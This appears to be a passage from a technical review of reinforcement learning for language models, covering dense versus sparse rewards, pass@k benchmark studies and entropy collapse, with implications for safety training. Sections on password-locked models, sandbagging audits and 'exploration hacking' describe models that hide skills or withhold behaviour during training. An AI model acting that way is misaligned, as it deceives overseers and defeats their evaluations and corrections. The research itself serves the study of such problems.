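|---|---|
| Set up a valid algebraic method | 0.05 |
| Find the correct relations between *x* and *y* | 0.05 |
| Apply the limits of −100 and 100 | 0.10 |
| Count at least one set of solutions correctly | 0.15 |
| Subtract the duplicate | 0.25 |

The credits rise so that the policy gains little by stopping after the easy steps. They add up to 0.60, the same as the reward for answering 118. Answering 117 earns 1. The reward function deducts points for repeating steps without making progress and for leaving out the final answer box.

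The unmodified model solved the problem in 3.9% of 128 samples before training, 10.2% after training with the sparse reward and 92.2% after training with the dense one. The version with the raised starting probability went from 26.6% to about 86% under either reward. The suppressed version never gave the right answer.

A sparse reward took the quotation from 3.5% to 99.9%, but took the AIME answer only from 3.9% to 10.2%, so no single starting probability separates success from failure. At 3.9%, about 27% of groups of eight would contain a correct solution, so the sparse reward gave some signal on the AIME problem, but apparently too little to learn a long solution in the training time allowed. Step-by-step credit made a large difference here by speeding up learning that was already possible in principle.

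### How small the starting probabilities were

In Clay and colleagues' experiments, dense rewards made two targets learnable, but the untrained model already produced them at rates of about one in 208 and one in 26. At either rate, 1,000 samples would have a more than 99% chance of including the target. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that an accurate, dense reward can teach behaviours with "vanishing support in the base model".

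The trained model also combined partial steps into solutions unlike the derivation used to raise the starting probability, but the untrained model might occasionally have written these solutions too.

In the AIME experiment, the suppressed model comes closest to a policy that never samples the answer. Under the dense reward, its average score rose to about 0.6, the most that a wrong answer can earn. It had relearned how to get full partial credit, either by completing the steps or by answering 118, but it still never wrote 117. Partial credit got the policy to the last step, but the original problem remained there, because if every rollout in a GRPO group earns 0.6, the rewards are identical and the update stops.

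Stronger evidence for dense rewards comes from programming. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game in which players build factories that sort robots by their coloured tapes. They invented a text language for the solutions so that it could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each. Zero successes in 12,800 attempts implies an average success rate below about 0.02%, well under the starting rates from which Clay and colleagues' models succeeded.

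Sun and colleagues first rewarded only programs that passed every test, and training made no progress. They then rewarded the fraction of tests passed. This reward rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. But at a rate of one in 10,000, the 768 rollouts in each step would still yield a complete success about every 13 steps. From this checkpoint, they switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly, and the final model solved essentially the whole family.

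This result contradicts the strict form of the third premise. Partial credit for programs that passed only some tests made programs that passed every test more likely, until the policy began to sample them. The sparse reward was then enough for the policy to learn the task. The same method failed on a harder family of puzzles, where the partial-credit score rose slightly but no program passed every test.

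### Dense rewards that fall silent

Some rewards that researchers call dense still depend on reaching the right answer. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested several of these rewards on a graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had to write out the path from the centre to a given end point, and it received no reward throughout training.

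VinePPO scores an intermediate step by having the policy finish the answer from just before the step and from just after it, several times each. The score is the difference between the two success rates. When every attempt fails, both rates are zero and so is the score. Another method has a helper model finish the answers instead. Prakash and Buvanesh supplied helpers that solved about 65% and 85% of the graphs, and these produced non-zero scores for at least half of the steps. The policy still degenerated into repeating characters, perhaps because steps that were useful to the helper weren't useful to the policy.

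A reward based on the steps themselves avoids the first difficulty. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes one that gives a signal even when every sampled answer is wrong.

Prakash and Buvanesh succeeded by changing the prompts. When half the training graphs had five branches of five nodes, the model learned to solve these and then the ten-branch graphs, using an ordinary sparse reward. Theorems about a single prompt don't cover this transfer between prompts. Not every easy problem helped. The model learned to check two branches and give up when trained with two-branch graphs, and to look up the answer directly when trained with graphs that had very short branches. Mixing all the sizes worked, so the trainer didn't need to know in advance which ones would help.

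Sun and colleagues also found that only some kinds of practice helped. Practice on one family of Manufactoria puzzles prepared the model for the family it had failed, as both involved matching colour patterns, but practice on a similarly difficult family that involved comparing numbers did not. Both experiments used small models on artificial tasks, but they suggest that sharing a method with the target task matters more than the level of difficulty. For safety training, the corresponding question is whether refusing an easy prompt relies on the same internal features as refusing a hard one.

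### Who could write the reward for aligned behaviour?

In all the successful examples, the researchers knew a lot about the goal. Clay and colleagues had the exact target sentence for comparison, and for the AIME problem they knew the solution, its main steps and the most likely mistake. Sun and colleagues had test cases. *ExpRL* (2026), which uses partial credit to prepare models for sparse-reward training in mathematics, needs reference solutions to detect progress.

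Some aligned behaviour can be graded by degree. A trainer could give more reward to answers with fewer dangerous details, which might lead a policy from full compliance towards refusal. Honesty is harder to grade this way. A deceptive answer can consist almost entirely of true statements, so a skilled deception would earn nearly full marks if each true statement were rewarded. A trainer who can already tell the honest answer from the deceptive one could demonstrate the honest answer instead of waiting for the policy to find it.

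Partial credit can also reinforce a halfway answer, like the pleasant evasion in the coverage-collapse example. If a dangerous answer with a warning earns 0.6, a policy that almost never refuses may learn to add warnings but not to refuse, much as the suppressed model stayed at 0.6 on the AIME problem.

A wrong partial-credit reward can make a policy worse, not just stall its learning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that rewarding plausible-looking steps can teach a policy to sound correct while becoming less reliable. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, had a similar problem when they replaced a pass-or-fail test of code with graded scores from GPT-3.5. Training sped up at first, but the code later got worse because the highest-rated programs weren't always correct.

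### Hidden skills and absent skills

Greenblatt and colleagues studied another reason a model might almost never give good answers, which is that it has the skill but doesn't use it. In their terms, a model *possesses* a capability if some reasonable prompt, one that doesn't itself supply the skill, brings it out. The capability is *hidden* from a developer who doesn't know such a prompt.

"Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models" created hidden skills by fine-tuning a model to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one when it didn't. In mathematics, for example, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights used its full ability after the password and otherwise imitated Pythia-1B. The researchers did the same for programming, multiple-choice questions and finding faults in code, then tried to recover the skills without using the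 password.

Supervised fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the lost performance on tasks with long answers, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations from one subject also unlocked other subjects, even when each had its own password. Poor demonstrations recovered less performance, no matter how many Greenblatt and colleagues used.

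In the reinforcement learning experiments, correct answers earned a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. In *expert iteration*, the model generated 640 answers per round and trained on the best 64, for 50 rounds. In another method, the model generated two answers to each of 1,100 problems, trained on the pairs in which one answer was better, and repeated this 12 times. Each method therefore used about 30,000 graded answers, and each recovered most of the locked skill in programming and in finding faults.

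Recovery depended on how well the model performed while locked. The models that imitated Pythia-1B solved so few mathematics problems that reinforcement learning had few correct answers to reinforce and recovered less of their skill. When the locked behaviour was a fixed random distribution over tokens, reinforcement learning generally failed. In their summary of the work, Roger and Greenblatt say that the starting model "has to be really bad" for reinforcement learning to fail.

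The gap between the two kinds of training shows why it matters whether a skill is hidden or absent. When a skill is hidden, the network can already compute the right answer, and training only has to change when it does so. The same change can work for every problem, which probably explains why one demonstration can be enough. Training has to build the computation too if the skill is absent. Sampling without the password may produce no correct answer in either case, so a developer can't tell from a zero in a pass@k test whether the skill is hidden or absent.

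Later work has mostly confirmed that hidden skills are easy to recover with the right data. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, locked versions of the much larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and restored full performance with one correct demonstration of the task. Demonstrations of tasks they hadn't locked didn't help, and neither did training the models to stop refusing. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports a method that recovers locked skills by adjusting a model's internal activations instead of fine-tuning it, which is further evidence that the locked models still had the skills. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still treats supervised fine-tuning as a strong method that needs few demonstrations.

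Many models that comply with every dangerous request can probably still refuse, since their pretraining text contains many examples of people saying no. A developer could check by looking for a system prompt that makes the model refuse. If one exists, a handful of demonstrations might be enough to correct the model, even if on-policy sampling would take millions of rollouts to produce a refusal. It's much less clear that a model which deceives whenever doing so is to its advantage has a hidden honest policy that would be as easy to bring out.

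*Exploration Hacking*, a 2026 paper by Jang and colleagues, reports that researchers have trained models to withhold a behaviour during reinforcement learning so that training does not reinforce it.

### Small models and artificial suppression

Most of these experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters and a target that a program could check. The quotation experiment uses a single string and the AIME experiment a single problem, so neither tests whether a correction carries over to new situations. Aligned answers may also be easier to find than one exact quotation, because they can be worded in many ways.

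Artificial suppression may make recovery look harder than it usually is. Clay and colleagues pushed the target's probability down directly, and their 10,000 samples are too few to distinguish a rate of one in 100,000 from one in a trillion. Under the two-answer formula, the escape times at these two rates differ by a factor of ten million. Failure to recover a suppressed sentence is therefore weak evidence about a behaviour that is merely uncommon.

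Password-locking may err in the opposite direction. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models on good answers while locking them, which kept the skill prominent in the network. Even the weak behaviour imitated an attempt at the task. They warn that a naturally hidden skill might be less prominent, and that a real model might never sample the partial successes that reinforcement learning used in their experiments. In a small test with models trained from scratch, models locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked later by fine-tuning.

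## Benchmark studies of whether training reaches answers the base model never gave

Experiments that set the starting probability by hand cover only a few targets. Benchmark studies test models trained in the usual way on hundreds or thousands of problems, to see whether training made any of the problems solvable for the first time. Most find that training makes a few problems solvable but makes a larger number unsolvable.

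### Comparing pass@k at large k

The test draws the same number of answers per problem from the base model and the trained model, often 256 or more, and checks them all. At *k* = 1, pass@k is the ordinary success rate, and at large *k* it approaches the share of problems a model ever solves. If training only makes existing successes more frequent, the trained model should lead at *k* = 1, but the base model should catch up as *k* grows. If training adds new abilities, the trained model should stay ahead.

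For example, suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of attempts. Its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@256 is over 99%. If training raises the success rate to 80% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, pass@1 rises to 40% but pass@256 falls to 50%.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, to versions trained by RLVR, mostly with GRPO. In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models led at *k* = 1, but the base models usually overtook them once *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at *k* = 128.

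They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

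Most of the improvement on the test problems came in the first 150 training steps, and most of the loss came afterwards. Three of the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared finished slightly above the base model's pass@256 on the test problems, and the other three finished slightly below it. Raising the number of rollouts from 8 to 32 improved pass@128 a little, but the base model still overtook the trained one.

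Lists of the individual problems show the same thing. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On about 50 consecutive programming problems, a trained coding model failed to solve four that its starting model could solve, and solved one that its starting model could not.

Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that the base model already contains all the trained model's lines of reasoning. Their evidence is perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens. The trained model's answers to two AIME problems had low perplexity under the base model. But two problems are a small sample, and an average can hide a decisive step that the base model would almost never take. A single token with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity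 of an otherwise ordinary 1,000-token answer by only about 1.4%.

### Problems gained and lost

Pass@k can stay level while a model starts solving some problems and stops solving others, so Wu and colleagues counted the problems that only the trained model solved and those that only the base model solved. For the six main comparisons, they drew 4,096 or 8,192 answers to each mathematics problem and 1,024 or 2,048 to each question in other subjects. They drew 256 for OLMo.

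| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Even if training changed nothing, sampling luck would produce some gains and losses, but in about equal numbers. A split of 163 to 36 is far too uneven to be luck. The splits for Phi-4-reasoning-plus and OLMo are small enough that luck could explain them.

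Critics of this view offer ProRL, a recipe for prolonged training, as their main counterexample. According to Wu and colleagues, its developers argue that RLVR can greatly expand a model's reasoning in fields where the base model is poorly trained. The developers added a KL penalty and regularly reset the reference policy to sustain exploration, but the trained models still lost far more solvable problems than they gained. The base model solved 93.3% of the 2024 AIME problems within 8,192 attempts, while the first ProRL version solved 83.3%.

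Results outside mathematics give the developers' claim some support, since version 2 gained 39 of its 48 new problems there. The totals also leave out Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles on which ProRL had trained. On three of those tasks, including colouring graphs with 20 vertices, ProRL stayed ahead of the base model up to the largest number of samples. The base model occasionally succeeded on these tasks, so training may have combined steps that the base model could already do unreliably. On other tasks the lead disappeared. ProRL coloured hard graphs correctly 96% of the time, compared with 12% for the base model, but both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. In a task about counting legs, ProRL scored 28% on the first attempt and the base model 4%, but after 1,024 attempts the base model had reached 40% and ProRL only 30%.

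Further training need not cause losses on this scale. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with either supervised fine-tuning or DAPO, a reinforcement learning method, and drew 256 answers per problem. On OlympiadBench, supervised fine-tuning gained 49 problems and lost 25, while DAPO gained 25 and lost 61.

### Mazes the base model never solved

Pretraining data contains a lot of mathematics and programming, so a base model may already have some chance of solving most benchmark problems. Shen, Zhi and colleagues (2025), in *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?*, looked for a task where the base model has almost no chance. They showed pictures of mazes to Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that accepts images, and asked for the moves from start to goal. They trained it with GRPO on 4,700 mazes with paths of at most five steps and two turns, then tested it on mazes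 with paths of up to ten steps.

| Path length | Base, pass@1 | Base, pass@1024 | Trained, pass@1 | Trained, pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1% | 69% | 61.1% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 17% | 29.9% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 7.6% | 100% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 41% |
| 7 | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 14% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On mazes with two turns, the base model had no successes even with 512 samples, while the trained model succeeded about 10% of the time. This is much clearer evidence of expansion than any of the mathematics benchmarks. It does not show that a sparse reward can do the same, because Shen and colleagues gave credit for each correct move at the start of a path. The five-step mazes therefore produced a reward signal even when no rollout reached the goal.

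The base model's failure to solve any five-step maze within 1,024 attempts is also odd. With four directions to choose from, a random five-move path has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right, so guessing such paths would solve about 63% of these mazes in that many attempts. The model's errors must have been systematic, such as a habit of giving paths of the wrong length or in a form the checker rejected. Training on short mazes may have removed such a habit as well as teaching the model to navigate.

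The results for six and seven steps matter most for the third premise of the argument for a hard limit, that an answer becomes more likely only if it is sampled. Training included no mazes of these lengths, so no rollout contained their solutions, yet those solutions became likely enough to sample.

### The overtraining argument

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems for 20 epochs, or passes through the data, with eight rollouts per problem in each epoch. On three other benchmarks, the base model had failed all 256 attempts at each of 265 problems. The trained model could solve 70 of these after two epochs, but only 38 after 20. By then, it could also no longer solve 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve.

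Yuan and colleagues explain the losses with a calculation about pass@k. If a problem has success probability *p*, a small increase in *p* raises its pass@k at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right]=k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

For *k* = 256, pass@*k* rises with *p* at a rate of 256 when *p* is zero and about 4 × 10⁻¹³ when *p* is 1/8. If one of eight rollouts is correct and *p* is in fact 1/8, pass@256 is already within about one part in 10¹⁵ of 100%. Further updates on that problem can make correct answers more frequent, but they can't meaningfully raise its pass@256, and they can still narrow the policy. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

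But one success in eight doesn't prove that *p* is near 1/8. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem will also succeed occasionally, and its pass@256 on that problem is only 23%. Yuan and colleagues allow for this uncertainty by averaging over the possible values of *p*. A problem with one success then has about 3% as much room for improvement as a problem with none. The argument also treats each problem separately, but an update on a problem the model can already solve might help with a harder one through the shared weights, as practice on small graphs did for Prakash and Buvanesh's model.

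Yuan and colleagues tested the argument with training runs that each updated only on groups with a particular number of successes. Updating only on groups with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on both benchmarks they report. Updating on groups with more successes tended to lower it, and the drop grew with the number of successes.

Under GRPO, groups without successes would have given the model no learning signal. The settings Yuan and colleagues list imply that their trial gave each failure a reward of −1 and did not normalise rewards within the group, so eight failures produce eight penalties instead of eight zeros. As in the softmax example, these penalties mainly raise the probability of alternatives that are already common, so they work best in mathematics when wrong answers are scattered and the right one is fairly common.

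A group without successes also doesn't mean that the model can't solve the problem. Yuan and colleagues calculate that a model with a 99% chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) will still fail eight times in a row about 87% of the time. So the trial shows that a policy can improve by learning from groups of failures, but not that it can do so on problems where it never succeeds.

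The proposed method gives most weight to groups with no successes, less to groups with one to three, and none to the rest. Its pass@256 equalled the base model's on OlympiadBench (78.5%) and was almost the same on Minerva (81.1% against 80.9%). Ordinary policy gradient had fallen to 68.7% and 72.4% on these benchmarks. On the 2025 AIME, the method's pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a difference of three problems out of 30 in a single training run. The method seems to prevent losses more than it produces gains.

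### Where the losses occur

In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) uses the term *pass@k inversion* for cases where training raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k at large *k*. Zhou reports that the losses occur on "boundary prompts", which the base model solves in less than 10% of attempts but has a better than 40% chance of solving at least once in 256 attempts. This implies a success probability above about 0.2% per attempt.

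When the base model rarely solves a prompt, a group of eight samples often contains no correct answer, so GRPO learns little from that prompt directly. Meanwhile, updates on other prompts concentrate the policy through the shared weights, and the rare correct answer may disappear before training has reinforced it often enough. Easy prompts avoid this problem because correct answers keep appearing, and prompts that the base model never solves have no correct answers to lose.

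Zhou reports that GRPO lost an average of 654 boundary prompts and that a KL penalty applied only to risky prompts cut this to 91. These figures are unreliable. Zhou also reports only 201 losses over all prompts, which should include the boundary prompts. The pass@1 and pass@256 scores for the base model and the first GRPO run match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal place on both benchmarks, although Zhou presents them as new measurements.

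Yuan and colleagues' counts give better evidence for the same idea. Of the 152 problems their model had lost by the end, the base model had solved 120 of them fewer than five times each in 256 attempts. Part of this pattern is inevitable, since a model is unlikely to go from solving a problem half the time to never solving it, but most of the lost answers were still ones the base model rarely gave.

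### Lucky guesses, false zeros and short answers

When *k* is large, a model can score well by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would get about 64% of the problems right within 1,024 attempts and nearly all of them within 8,192. Language models don't guess uniformly, but the base model's 93.3% at 8,192 attempts is weak evidence that it can reach those answers by reasoning.

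Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions to the problems that each model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of the base model's 25 hardest solved problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. On the 2024 AIME, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the counts were five out of six for the base model, with one ambiguous case left out, and four out of six for the trained model. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the overall pattern at these sample sizes, although the AIME check is very small. The same pattern in programming is also evidence against guessing, because a random program rarely passes a full set of tests.

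Another criticism is that pass@k treats one success in 1,024 attempts the same as 500. A measure called Cover@τ instead counts the problems on which at least a fraction τ of a model's answers are correct. Suppose a base model solves two problems 1% of the time each, and training raises one to 90% and lowers the other to zero. The base model scores higher on pass@1024, but the trained model scores higher on Cover@τ with τ at 10%. A high threshold is more relevant to how a model behaves in use, but very small success rates matter for what on-policy training can reinforce, because they determine whether a good answer will ever appear.

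A model that fails every attempt at a problem may still have a small chance of solving it. With 95% confidence, that chance is below about 1.2% after 256 failed attempts, 0.3% after 1,024 and 0.04% after 8,192. A problem can therefore appear newly solvable just by luck. If the chance of success hasn't changed, a single success is as likely to fall in the later batch of 256 answers as in the earlier one, but five successes would all fall in the later batch only about 3% of the time. By this standard, the evidence for new abilities in Yuan and colleagues' run is weak. Only three of the 38 problems gained by the end were solved five or more times, whereas the base model had solved 32 of the lost problems at least five times.

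Evaluation settings can also make a rare answer impossible to sample. Yue, Wu, Yuan and their colleagues all used top-*p* sampling at 0.95, which at each step keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. If training makes one continuation dominant, this rule may exclude an alternative that still has a few percent of the probability, so the policy may still assign some probability to some of the answers that appear lost.

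Limits on answer length cause a similar problem. Yuan and colleagues stopped answers at 4,096 tokens, compared with 16,384 for Yue and colleagues and 32,768 for Wu and colleagues. An unfinished answer usually counts as wrong. The average length of DAPO-32B's answers grew from 1,426 to 4,989 tokens during training, so a limit of 4,096 would cut off many of them. Yuan and colleagues trained their model with an even shorter limit, so it could not learn solutions that needed more tokens.

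### Transfer to problems outside the training set

When a study tests a model on problems outside its training set, training has never sampled answers to them, so any gain or loss must come from transfer through the shared weights. The benchmark results are therefore more relevant to the third premise than to whether an unsampled answer can receive an update of its own.

Benchmark studies show that useful transfer happens but has a limited range. In Shen and colleagues' model, training on five-step mazes transferred to seven-step mazes but not to eight-step ones. It also transferred to less similar tasks. On maps of hiking trails, which the model had never trained on, its score for route length improved from 2.29 to 1.47, where 1 is the shortest possible route. Supervised fine-tuning on the same mazes improved the score only to 1.90.

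Transfer can also do harm. In Yue and colleagues' run, pass@256 fell more on the test problems (5.2 points) than on the training problems (2.9 points). This effect could be useful against hidden misbehaviour, since training may make a rare bad answer rarer without ever sampling it. But the narrowing is not specific to bad answers, and it may not reduce a fault that is rare on the training prompts but common on other kinds of prompts.

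### From mathematics to conduct

Mathematics benchmarks may overstate how hard some misbehaviour is to correct. A wrong answer in mathematics often means that the model lacks a skill, and a new skill may need many correct steps in sequence. A model that gives dangerous advice may already be able to refuse, much as the password-locked models already had their skills. Learning when to use an existing ability could generalise across prompts more easily than learning a new proof technique. A policy can also still refuse reliably after losing most of its ways of wording a refusal.

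Other differences suggest the opposite. A program can check the answers to mathematics problems, and a correct final number earns the reward regardless of the model's motives. Honesty can't be checked this way, so if the reward model misjudges it, the narrowing that makes a model reliably give correct solutions would make it reliably evasive instead.

Pass@k is also the wrong measure for safety, because it gives full credit for one success in *k* attempts. A model that refuses a dangerous request 99.9% of the time has a nearly perfect pass@1 but a 63% chance of complying at least once in 1,000 attempts. A safety test would have to measure the chance that all *k* answers are acceptable, which none of these studies reports.

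## Attempts to widen sampling without outside answers

On-policy training often makes a policy's answers less varied, and the benchmark studies suggest that some rare correct answers disappear. Researchers have tried to prevent this, and even to produce new answers, without showing the policy outside examples. They sample more randomly, reward variety or change which sampled answers the update favours. Most of these methods help a policy keep answers it already gives occasionally, but there is much less evidence that they help it find answers it almost never gives.

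### How entropy collapses

Entropy measures how uncertain the policy is about its next token. If token *i* has probability π_i, the entropy at that position is

$$H=-\sum_i \pi_i\log\pi_i$$

An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and a 99-to-1 choice has an entropy of 0.06. Researchers usually average entropy over all positions in the sampled answers. In *entropy collapse*, the average falls to nearly zero during training, and the policy writes much the same answer every time.

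The collapse starts with answers that are both common and good. They appear in many rollouts, so training reinforces them often, and each increase takes probability from the alternatives, including other good answers. The next batch then contains even more of the common answer. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, express this as a formula for a tabular policy:

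$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\text{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\;\pi(a)A(a)\big)$$

Here η is the step size and *A*(*a*) is the advantage of choice *a*. When likelier choices have higher advantages, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. For example, a policy that makes one of two choices 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.33. Entropy falls to 0.20 if that choice is right and training raises its probability to 95%, but rises to 0.50 if the other choice is right and training raises its probability from 10% to 20%.

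Correcting a misaligned policy should therefore raise entropy at first, because the good answer starts out rare. Most of the fall in entropy comes from prompts the policy already answers well. In a run with Qwen2.5-7B, Cui and colleagues found that the covariance was higher on easy prompts than on hard ones and stayed positive throughout training.

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested a related explanation by training on positive and negative advantages separately. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on tokens with zero or positive advantages, entropy ended at 0.015, compared with 0.88 when they used only tokens with zero or negative advantages. Rewarding a sampled answer usually raises the probability of something already likely, while penalising one spreads its probability over the alternatives.

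### The measured relation between entropy and reward

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 updates accounted for 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the improvement in scores. By update 800, these figures had reached 94% and 93%, so the remaining two-thirds of training changed both very little.

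In runs with no measures to preserve entropy, the validation score *R* closely followed

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the model and its training data. As entropy approaches zero, the score approaches a ceiling of *b* − *a*. Cui and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 36 steps of training for the Qwen2.5 models and used it to predict the next 200. The average error was 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming.

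A good fit doesn't prove that a policy has to lose entropy to improve, because both changes could result from the policy learning problems it can already solve some of the time. Cui and colleagues say the relation may not be universal, since other researchers saw different patterns with other models or with off-policy data. They also attribute the ceiling to the loss of entropy rather than to reinforcement learning itself.

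Jin and colleagues held a model's entropy near its starting level. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME kept rising and ended above that of the model whose entropy had collapsed, so a policy can improve without losing entropy. The correlation between entropy and scores was strongly negative for programming (−0.80) but weak for most of the mathematics benchmarks.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) gives further evidence against using entropy as a measure of progress. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with GTPO, a variant of GRPO, lost nearly all its entropy early in training but still solved 71.0% of MATH500, a set of competition problems. The best method in the comparison reached 77.2%. Entropy measures how varied the policy's tokens are, but it doesn't show whether any of its sampled answers are correct.

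### Higher temperature

The simplest way to get more varied rollouts is to raise the *temperature*. The sampler divides every logit by a number *T* before applying the softmax, which changes each probability to

$$\pi_i^{(T)}=\frac{\pi_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j\pi_j^{1/T}}$$

Doubling the temperature takes the square root of the odds between any two tokens. If a policy choosing between two tokens picks the right one 1% of the time, the odds are 1 to 99. Doubling the temperature changes them to about 1 to 9.95, which raises the probability to 9.1%. The effect is proportionally larger for rarer choices. A one-in-a-million choice becomes about one in a thousand, which is frequent enough to sample realistically during training.

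This can help when an answer depends on one unlikely token. But if the answer needs 20 independent choices that each initially have a 1% chance, its probability rises only from 10⁻⁴⁰ to about 1.6 × 10⁻²¹, so the trainer would still need about 6 × 10²⁰ samples on average to see it once.

A higher temperature also makes mistakes more likely elsewhere in the answer. Doubling it lowers a token's chance from 99% to 90.9%. If an answer needs one 1% choice and at least 26 tokens at 99%, doubling the temperature makes it less likely overall. The effect is greatest for long solutions, because they contain many routine tokens that have to be right.

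In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of sampling from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH, a collection of competition problems. For every kind of sampling except a temperature of 1.5, their method for picking varied answers from a pool reduced the number of answers they had to check. They suspect that the high temperature produced incoherent answers, which look novel but are seldom correct.

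Raising the sampling temperature may work better for refusals, if the opening words largely decide whether the model refuses or complies. A trainer could raise the temperature for those words only and sample the rest of the answer at the usual temperature. The rollouts would then come from a slightly different distribution than the policy's, so the trainer would need to correct the update for the difference or accept some bias.

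### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus adds α*H* to the training objective, where α sets its strength. It changes the policy itself, whereas temperature changes only how the trainer samples from it. In a tabular policy, the bonus pushes the logit of choice *i* by

$$\alpha\,\pi_i(-\log\pi_i-H)$$

This push is again roughly proportional to the choice's current probability. For a one-in-a-million choice, −log π_i is 13.8, so with α = 0.001 the bonus adds at most 1.4% to the push that the choice would get from a reward 1 above the mean. The bonus also raises the probability of rare bad choices as much as that of equally rare good ones. On its own, it would make the policy choose every token with equal probability and write gibberish.

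The strength of an entropy bonus, α, is hard to set. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, α = 0.001 reduced entropy collapse, but α = 0.002 made entropy climb continuously later in training. Cui and colleagues found ordinary entropy bonuses ineffective. Jin and colleagues got better results with an adaptive bonus, which applies only when entropy is below a target and grows stronger for as long as entropy stays below it.

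### Looser clipping and limits on individual tokens

GRPO's clipping also affects variety, because it mainly limits how much the probability of rare tokens can rise. When a trainer makes several updates from one batch, the algorithm compares each sampled token's current probability with its probability when the batch was drawn. With the usual limit of 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 20%. A token can therefore rise from 1% to about 1.2% in one batch, while a token at 90% would reach 100% before it met the limit.

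DAPO raises the upper limit to 0.28. If training reinforced a token with 1% probability as far as the limit in every batch, the token would reach 50% after about 16 batches instead of 22. But the looser limit makes no difference if the token never appears in a rollout.

In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) explain theoretically how both limits affect entropy. Clipping updates with positive advantages lowers entropy, and clipping those with negative advantages raises it, so a trainer can preserve entropy by loosening the upper limit or tightening the lower one. Jin and colleagues observed entropy changing in the same directions.

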